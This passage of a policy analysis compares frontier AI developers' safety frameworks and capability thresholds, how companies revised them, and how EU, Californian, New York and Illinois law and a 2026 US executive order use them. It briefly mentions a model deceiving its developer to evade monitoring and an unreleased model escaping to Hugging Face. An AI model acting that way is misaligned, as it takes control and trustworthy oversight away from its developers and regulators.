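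The scores rate only the documents, so a careful developer with a thin document scores lower than one that ignores its own detailed document. The scorers also didn't judge whether companies had set their thresholds in the right place. Groups that look beyond the frameworks rank the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators in six areas, also placed Google DeepMind higher. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

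### Why the texts don't predict decisions

Most of the frameworks include conditions for halting, but the companies' commitments to halt are weak. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting development in eight, and some form of accountability in all of them. It recorded only whether each subject appears. When Stelling and colleagues scored how firmly each company commits to stopping if its safeguards fall short, no company got more than 50 per cent and eight got 25 or less. xAI, for example, says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which counts as a halting condition but would not help anyone forecast a halt.

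The thresholds are similarly vague. Most companies use terms such as "severe" or "meaningful uplift" without saying how much harm or help qualifies, and none gives the probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it doesn't say whether it would release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing that, or would insist on one in a million.

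The twelve companies also set no measurable targets for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that may succeed. Under its framework, OpenAI must therefore judge for itself whether Astra's 91.5 per cent refusal rate is enough for a Critical model. Several companies promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now, so outsiders can't examine those safeguards until the model that needs them exists.

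Companies are better at describing who decides. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent on their procedures for approving or refusing a model. But the procedure usually ends, as at OpenAI, with an executive who has wide discretion, so it is less helpful than the scores suggest. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for developing a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. That seems right, because a company's staff can ask what "severe" means, while a bank has only the document. It also fits how developers have used the frameworks.

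A measure in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR reprints, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Taken alone, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would now fail to provide an unreached tier in cybersecurity. Astra has reached Critical, the framework's highest level, so a far more dangerous successor would get the same rating.

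OpenAI may instead satisfy the code through a second document that it keeps for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. Anyone who quotes a level from either company should therefore check which document it comes from.

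### Comparing levels between developers

The biological thresholds set out earlier differ in which attackers they cover and in what they compare the model with. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. In the edition that METR quotes, Google compares the model with a world without generative AI. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

A model below Meta's threshold could be just as capable as one above OpenAI's. If two companies released equally capable models a month apart, and each model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, both would be High under OpenAI's test. The second might never reach Meta's threshold, because the first already makes the attack possible.

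Thresholds for automated AI research should be easier to compare because several companies express them as a speed-up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one of the most precise definitions in any framework. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The table compares this second test with the speed-ups that Stelling and colleagues quote from OpenAI and Google.

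| Developer | Speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five times as fast, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, observed or expected | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI |
| Google, version 2.0 | "Substantially" faster, for example twice | Rates from 2020 to 2024 |
| Google, version 3.0 | "Substantially" faster | "Historical rates" |

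If automation tripled a laboratory's rate of progress, the laboratory would be over Anthropic's threshold but well short of the speed-up OpenAI specifies. Under version 3.0 of Google's framework, its classification would depend on Google's judgment.

The difference between a twofold and a fivefold acceleration is larger than it looks, because progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Five times the rate would produce a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. The companies use different baselines, so these figures are only illustrative, but the two thresholds are not equivalent.

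Even a threshold with a number in it can be hard for outsiders to apply. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this means progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. METR recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Readers of the article can't tell whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, because they can't tell which kind of doubling METR found, and AI may already have been helping a year earlier.

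### What the companies have changed

OpenAI made its largest published revision in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). After the revision, it would consider releasing a model rated High if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. How much this loosened the rule depends on how much safeguards could already lower a model's rating under the old scheme.

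In the same revision, OpenAI reduced its scale to two levels and removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle it through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also said it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI might release even a critical-risk model once a rival had released a similar one. But OpenAI may make such an adjustment only if it confirms that the risks have really changed, acknowledges the adjustment publicly, judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise, and keeps its own safeguards at a more protective level.

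OpenAI began another revision in August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical. It said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", because more capable models also bring greater risks during training and testing. OpenAI has since set out much of that approach in separate posts, including the rules on safety documentation and internet access described earlier. In September it said it was working on a framework to codify the documentation rules. The April 2025 framework does not include the rules that have probably constrained OpenAI most since the summer.

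Anthropic's February 2026 revision, Version 3.0, changed more. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 divided that commitment into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The promise to delay now covers only the narrow case described earlier. Anthropic will grade itself on the public goals in its new safety roadmaps, but it says these are not hard commitments.

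Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Version 3.0 made that reasoning the basis of the policy rather than an exception. In return, Anthropic added regular Risk Reports, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of them and to approve the reviewers.

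Google and xAI revised their frameworks with less explanation, according to Stelling and colleagues. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one that had none. It also removed the names of three internal councils that had reviewed decisions. xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places between February and August 2025. The February draft committed xAI to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but under the August text it "may notify" them.

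### The dispute over rewriting

Critics object that companies tend to rewrite these schemes just as complying with them becomes burdensome. A promise to stop at a future threshold is easy to make while no model is near it. If the company can withdraw the promise when a model gets close, it will let down outsiders who relied on it in the very situation the promise was meant to cover.

xAI provides the clearest example. Stelling and colleagues note that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber ones in tests, and that the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. Anthropic eased its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first had to meet it. In Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentator's account of a public exchange in October 2026, the abandonment of unilateral commitments in version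 3.0 appears on a list of complaints that Nathan Calvin put to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The clauses about competitors could also let safety standards fall step by step. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second can cite the first to justify relaxing its own standard, and a third can then cite both. Each can truthfully claim that it added little to the existing risk, yet together they have lowered the standard for everyone. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor slows this process but does not prevent it, because a company can stay slightly above a standard that keeps falling.

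Developers reply that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to measure them. Anthropic's review of its first year supports this. The original policy called for tests with a sixfold safety margin in scale, but Anthropic found that its techniques could not make confident predictions about a margin that large, so it could not have met the requirement. A fixed threshold can also miss the real danger, as Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold may have done.

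Anthropic makes a different argument about pausing. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. This could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", which weakens its case, because it gave up a commitment over a problem it only expected, when it could have kept the commitment and stated the conditions for leaving it.

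Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly choices, including aggressive biological filters and the delay of Mythos. The Los Angeles Times reported that at Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He may well mean it, and the six-week training delay is some evidence that he does. But he gave no threshold, so outsiders would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

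The developers have the better argument about the wording of thresholds, which should improve as testing improves. But that alone is no reason to apply new wording to a model a company has already tested. A developer could apply each revision only to later models, or publish the rating the current model would have received under the old text. Either practice would let developers update thresholds as the evidence changes and remove most of the suspicion about timing. Neither would settle the argument about pausing, because a company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to avoid a binding promise to pause, however well it can measure danger.

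Notice of changes is the easiest need to meet, and Anthropic largely meets it by publishing reasons and marked-up copies for most revisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, also lists the changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. But Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. A bank with a rule about Anthropic's levels would have had to reread the policy roughly once a month in the first half of 2026.

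### Who checks that developers keep to their frameworks

For a long time, developers mostly judged for themselves whether they were following their frameworks. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own lapses, which few companies do voluntarily. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic also judged for itself that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the missed deadline partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work.

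The companies promised little outside scrutiny in their frameworks. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, all twelve scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report without interference, and seven scored zero on internal audit. G42 promised annual external audits, and Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but Anthropic's review was limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive received and signed a report on a model, but would not assess whether the report was right.

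Outsiders have caught some breaches without special access. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them, and anyone could see that it was missing. It is much harder for outsiders to detect a threshold set conveniently high or a test run badly.

Outside access has improved in 2026. Besides the four groups that OpenAI agreed to admit, Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its systems and safety practices as employees, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). METR has also examined the substance of Anthropic's risk reporting. According to Zvi's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. A review of procedure alone could not have produced that criticism. The August Risk Report also includes a review of one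 of its risk assessments by Claude, but this is not an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

These arrangements still depend on the developer's consent. Anthropic plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years on a partnership with Accenture, which will match that amount, to expand the capacity for independent assessments. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law specifies what those auditors must examine. Amodei now wants similar legal requirements for frontier AI. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block a model's release, internal use or even training.

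## How laws use levels, compute thresholds and developers' own frameworks

Some of what Amodei wants already exists in a weaker form. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to frontier developers, and these laws all rely to some degree on levels the developers write themselves.

Legislators can regulate models according to a proxy for danger that is easy to measure, usually the computing power used in training. They can require developers to write their own levels and penalise any that don't follow them. Or they can define common capability levels, so that "High" would mean the same thing and carry the same duties at every company. The EU and the three states use compute to decide which models to regulate, then mostly leave developers to define the levels. None of them has enacted a common scale, and China and South Korea don't appear to have one either.

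### The EU's compute threshold and the companies' own tiers

The EU's AI Act has a single category for the most powerful general-purpose models, called "models with systemic risk". It covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations qualifies. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can argue that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its autonomy or how many businesses use it.

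This category comes closest to a common capability level in any of these laws. But it has only one level, so it doesn't distinguish a model that OpenAI rates Critical from one that falls short of High. The Act's better-known "high-risk" category classifies uses, such as credit scoring. A legal commentary published by Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a jet engine that could go into many kinds of aircraft.

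Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, leaves that judgement to the developer but sets a procedure for making it. Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and developers that don't sign must show it by other means.

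A signatory defines measurable systemic risk tiers in advance. It then tests the model against them and decides whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model, hold it back or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again. As written, this ties release decisions to risk tiers more tightly than any of the American statutes do, although the company still writes the tiers and makes the decision.

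The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand the documents in which a company defined its tiers and placed its model in one, and it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

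None of these powers depends directly on a tier. To fine a company, the Commission has to show a breach of the Act. It isn't enough that a model reached the company's highest tier, or that the company broke a rule in its own framework. A badly chosen tier could help show a breach, though. For example, a company that set a tier so high that no realistic test would put a model there would have failed to assess the risk properly.

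The guidance on systemic risk includes staged access and vetted users, and Mondaq presents Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos to vetted partners as exactly what the guidance suggests. The restriction was therefore compatible with the code, but that doesn't establish that an EU tier caused it. Anthropic said it restricted access because of the danger of misuse.

### What California requires

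California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside the California law. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work out of the original training run.

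The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

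The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so the law permits a level scheme but doesn't require one. It also lets the developer decide where to set the thresholds and what safeguards apply when a model reaches them.

A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Internal use doesn't count as release, but every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through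 a records request.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, whatever the model's level. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also trigger a report if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face could therefore go unreported under the loss-of-control rule if nobody was hurt.

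### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law, but amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 brought the two close together, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the two statutes point by point and lists the required frameworks and release reports as identical, along with the compute and revenue thresholds. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

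The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets this office make rules that require developers to send it their frameworks. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, words that California's statute lacks. These two provisions could let New York press for more precise thresholds, but the bill gives the office no express power to reject a threshold as too high.

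Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, but large developers don't need a framework until 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). They must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind in the United States.

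Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor would see unredacted documents and report whether the developer had substantially complied. The report would explain any material deviation and assess whether senior staff had real power to carry out the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee couldn't depend on the result. Levi and colleagues confirm that under the final law the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

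This goes well beyond the procedural review that Anthropic once promised, because the auditor has to compare what the developer did with what its framework required. But the developer writes the framework, so an auditor could find that the developer had fully complied even if the framework allowed it to release a very dangerous model.

### When breaking a framework becomes unlawful

All three states make it a civil violation for a large developer to fail to comply with its own framework, but the EU does not. Some summaries of California's law omit this violation. For instance, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents as violations, but leaves out breaches of the framework itself, which the statute includes.

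| Jurisdiction | When breaking one's own framework is unlawful | Maximum penalty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general |
| Illinois | From 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general |
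| EU | Only if the conduct also breaches the AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Commission, since 2 August 2026 |

The state penalties are small for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover. The EU could fine such a company up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But the state laws don't specify how to count violations, and a court might treat one bad decision as several. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could also cost it more than the fine.

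A breach requires a large developer to have broken a binding rule in the document that serves as its framework under the statute. If a framework provides that the company "may" shut down a dangerous system, the company can leave it running without breaking the framework. xAI's change from "would" to "may" in many places therefore matters more now than it did in 2025, when the wording had no legal force in California.

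OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how hard a breach might be to prove. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI continued some work on the model despite the halt rule in its Preparedness Framework, but the company could argue that its new controls satisfied that rule. It is also unclear which document counts as the company's framework under the statute, since OpenAI keeps a separate Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. If the halt rule appears only in the Preparedness Framework, and that document doesn't count, breaking the rule would not be an offence in itself.

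California and New York also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This exemption doesn't cover breaches of the framework itself, so a company that breaks a rule because it honestly misunderstood it can still be penalised, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

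### A threshold changed a month before release

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code, and its framework requires filters to refuse at least 95 per cent of prohibited requests before the company releases any model at its highest cyber level. Its new model is at that level, but the filters refuse only 90 per cent. On 1 March 2027 the company lowers the requirement to 85 per cent. On 1 April it releases the model in Europe and in all three states.

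California law gives the company 30 days after a material change, until 31 March, to publish the modified framework and a justification. By 1 April it must also publish the release report, with a summary of its risk assessments. If it does both truthfully, it has probably complied with the law, since 90 per cent meets the framework's new requirement of 85 per cent. The attorney general could sue over a late or misleading document, but the statute gives him no power to decide that the requirement is too low. An employee responsible for assessing such risks could also report a suspected violation to him and sue the company for any retaliation.

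Whether the release is lawful therefore depends on when the company amended its framework. If the company had released the model at 90 per cent without first changing the framework, it would have broken its own rule and faced a penalty. If it had released the model on 15 March, it could have published the change two weeks after customers started using the model. The attorney general might argue that the published framework, with its 95 per cent requirement, still applied on that day. The company might reply that the law lets it change the framework first and publish later. The statute doesn't specify which version applies between the change and its publication.

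New York's law leads to much the same result, and the state's own attorney general could sue. The new office might receive the amended framework directly if it has made a rule requiring this by then. Illinois requires no framework until 2028, so its attorney general could not act on the change. If the company did the same thing a year later, Illinois would impose the same 30-day deadline, and an auditor would eventually check whether the company had complied and would probably find that it had.

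The Commission would learn of the change sooner. The code gives a signatory five business days to send an updated framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the company would have until 8 March. It must also describe what it changed and why. Before releasing the model, it must give the office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The public might see less than in California, because the code calls for published summaries only where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

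The Commission would not have to accept the company's figure of 85 per cent. It could test the filters, conclude that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk, and require stronger protection. But it has no duty to approve the model before release, so the company could release it on 1 April while the office was still reading the report.

Publication has some value even when nobody can block the release. Outsiders only learned that Anthropic had eased its ASL-3 security standard because the company chose to publish a version history. SB 53 now makes large developers disclose and justify such changes, which should make convenient changes more embarrassing, but it gives them no reason to delay a change until after a release.

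### Who will be able to audit

Two more California laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, prepare for outside checks without requiring them. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, having been audited to a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary.

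AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry, due by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must have no interest that would compromise their independence and can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the California legislation as a first step towards later audit requirements.

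Other governments are considering similar schemes. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft that would have the federal government license verification organisations and require large developers to hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. These measures could eventually make levels more useful to regulators, since SB 813 requires each designated organisation to report its standards and methods every year. If several organisations settled on the same tests, a common way of measuring capability might emerge without a legislature having to write one.

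### Proposals for common levels

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposed common legal levels in 2023. It took the first three from Anthropic's original classification and defined a fourth itself. Each of the higher levels would require government approval.

| Level | Compute trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
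| ASL-1 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | None | Register with the national authority | Safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| ASL-3 | 10^26 | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve the developer's evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| ASL-4 | 10^27 | An international agency approves a safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof that the model is safe |

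Under this scheme, unlike under self-written frameworks, an authority would have set the limit, so the company in the example could not have lowered its own requirement. Two models at the same level would also have carried the same duties, whoever made them.

But the table also shows that a detailed legal scale can become badly outdated. Anthropic has since redefined its levels, so a legislature that had copied the table would now be enforcing definitions that Anthropic no longer uses. The ASL-4 requirement would have caused a bigger problem, because nobody knows how to prove formally that a large model is aligned with human values. In practice, the rule would have banned any model at that level. Supporters may see that as the right outcome, but a legislature should decide on a ban openly.

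California may now move partway towards common rules. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a process he had ordered in September, with advice from four experts, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the political theorist Rob Reich. Under the recommendations, as Random Length News reported, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations impose no duties yet because they are proposals for legislation, as Varona (2026) noted for the legal news service Law360.

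The state could set a baseline standard without using levels, by requiring every company to pass the same security test. Another recommendation, to give California the power to cap recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors), would be hard to carry out without levels. The state would have to define how much automation is too much, and the companies' own thresholds vary too widely to offer much guidance.

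There is little evidence of a common scale outside Europe and the United States. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses training compute to identify the models whose developers must assess and reduce safety risks, and its decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, regardless of the underlying model's capability. Chinese authorities have also published guidance on grading AI risks, which is closer to a level scheme but isn't legally binding. Both countries regulate partly through decrees and technical standards that they can revise quickly, so their rules are less settled than those of the EU or the three states.

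### Whether compute is a good place to start

Compute thresholds suit legislators because they are easy to apply. California's statute requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the statute's definitions every year, and to consider whether companies can apply them in advance, how simple they are and whether outsiders can verify them. Compute thresholds are simple, and companies can apply them in advance. They are harder for outsiders to verify, because developers don't always publish how much compute they used, but a capability that only the developer has tested would be even harder to verify.

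*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert review that influenced SB 53, warned California's legislators that compute is a poor proxy for danger, according to a summary in Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepts that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

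The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because investors can fund a very capable laboratory long before it has $500 million in sales. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model using five times California's compute threshold. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not need a framework, so the state would have no levels to enforce.

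None of this is a strong argument against using compute as a first filter. The EU's approach is better than the states' because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that used little compute, and a developer can contest the presumption based on compute. California would need to change its statute to cover a dangerous model that used little compute.

### Whether developers should write the levels

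The best argument for letting developers write their own levels is that they can revise them faster than a legislature could as testing improves. Developers also already had frameworks, so the states could make existing promises legally binding without first defining "severe" risk, and prosecutors would have something to enforce even if a framework was weak.

However, the law now penalises a company for breaking a strict promise but not for declining to make one. A careful developer that commits to a 95 per cent standard for its filters takes on a legal risk that a rival avoids by promising "appropriate" filters. If companies respond by making their frameworks vaguer, the legal duty to comply could leave outsiders with less to rely on than they had when the promises were voluntary. Establishing whether this has happened would require comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026.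 Anthropic has moved away from listing controls in advance, but that change has other plausible explanations.

The companies' levels aren't equivalent, so an attorney general can check whether each company follows its own framework but can't tell which company is taking more risk. Common levels would solve this only if regulators had tests good enough to place models on the scale, and developers often lack such tests.

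A compromise would be to set a few minimum definitions in law and leave the tests and safeguards to developers, who could always be stricter. For example, a state could define the point at which a model gives a novice serious help with a known pathogen, and require every large developer to report whether its model has reached that point. The state could also bar a developer from weakening a requirement for a model it has already tested. This second rule would not require agreement on how to measure danger, and it would have stopped the release in the earlier example.

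The state laws may not last long enough for anyone to try this. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

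## What governments relied on when they acted on particular models

The United States has no federal law like California's SB 53. Bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that none has become law. Even so, a federal order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide, and in the same month OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group at first. No statute defined which models were too dangerous, so officials could have relied on the capability or risk level the developer had assigned, a test of their own or a reported incident, or given no public reason.

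### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It creates one federal category for powerful models, the "covered frontier model". Whether a model belongs in it depends only on the model's "advanced cyber capabilities", not on whether it can help with biological weapons or automated AI research.

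The process has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way of benchmarking cyber capabilities, with a threshold for coverage.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials.
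4. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

The order does not mention developers' levels. A model that OpenAI rates Critical is not automatically covered, and the government can cover an Anthropic model even though Anthropic has no threshold for cyber attacks.

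Coverage can also widen access to a model. The order directs CISA to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and other operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Federal coverage is partly a way to get a powerful model to defenders first, whereas a Critical rating from OpenAI mainly obliges the company to add protections.

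All of this is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change to 30 days because companies could run the review alongside their other preparations. He also said, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), that the process was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", but the order contains no such limit.

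Lawyers have questioned how voluntary the arrangement will be in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but points to the institutions the order creates, including the classified benchmarks and the review window. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although the government will have a say in who gets a new model first.

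### A framework the public can't read

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said they met the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then declined to publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public could not find out, among other things, which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

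Most of what is known comes from people who attended briefings. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees' access would be limited. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release.

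This definition is less closely tied to capability than the order suggests, because it excludes open models, and whether a model is closed-source does not affect how well it can break into a network. If two models had the same hacking ability and one developer planned to publish its model's weights, the definition would cover only the other model. The published model would be harder to control, because nobody could recall it and users could remove its filters. The exclusion looks like a policy of protecting open models rather than a judgement that they are safer.

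Asking for near-final versions lets the government test roughly what customers will get. But it gives officials little warning of what a model might do inside the company, and the model that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased.

By 9 September, companies and officials had still not agreed on how to define a covered model or who would review it, according to people who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). One of them summarised the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. If that is accurate, the NSA's benchmark matters less than it seems, because it applies only to models that developers choose to submit. Developers' own levels might then play an informal role, because a company that had just rated its model Critical in cybersecurity would find it awkward to explain why it had not contacted the NSA.

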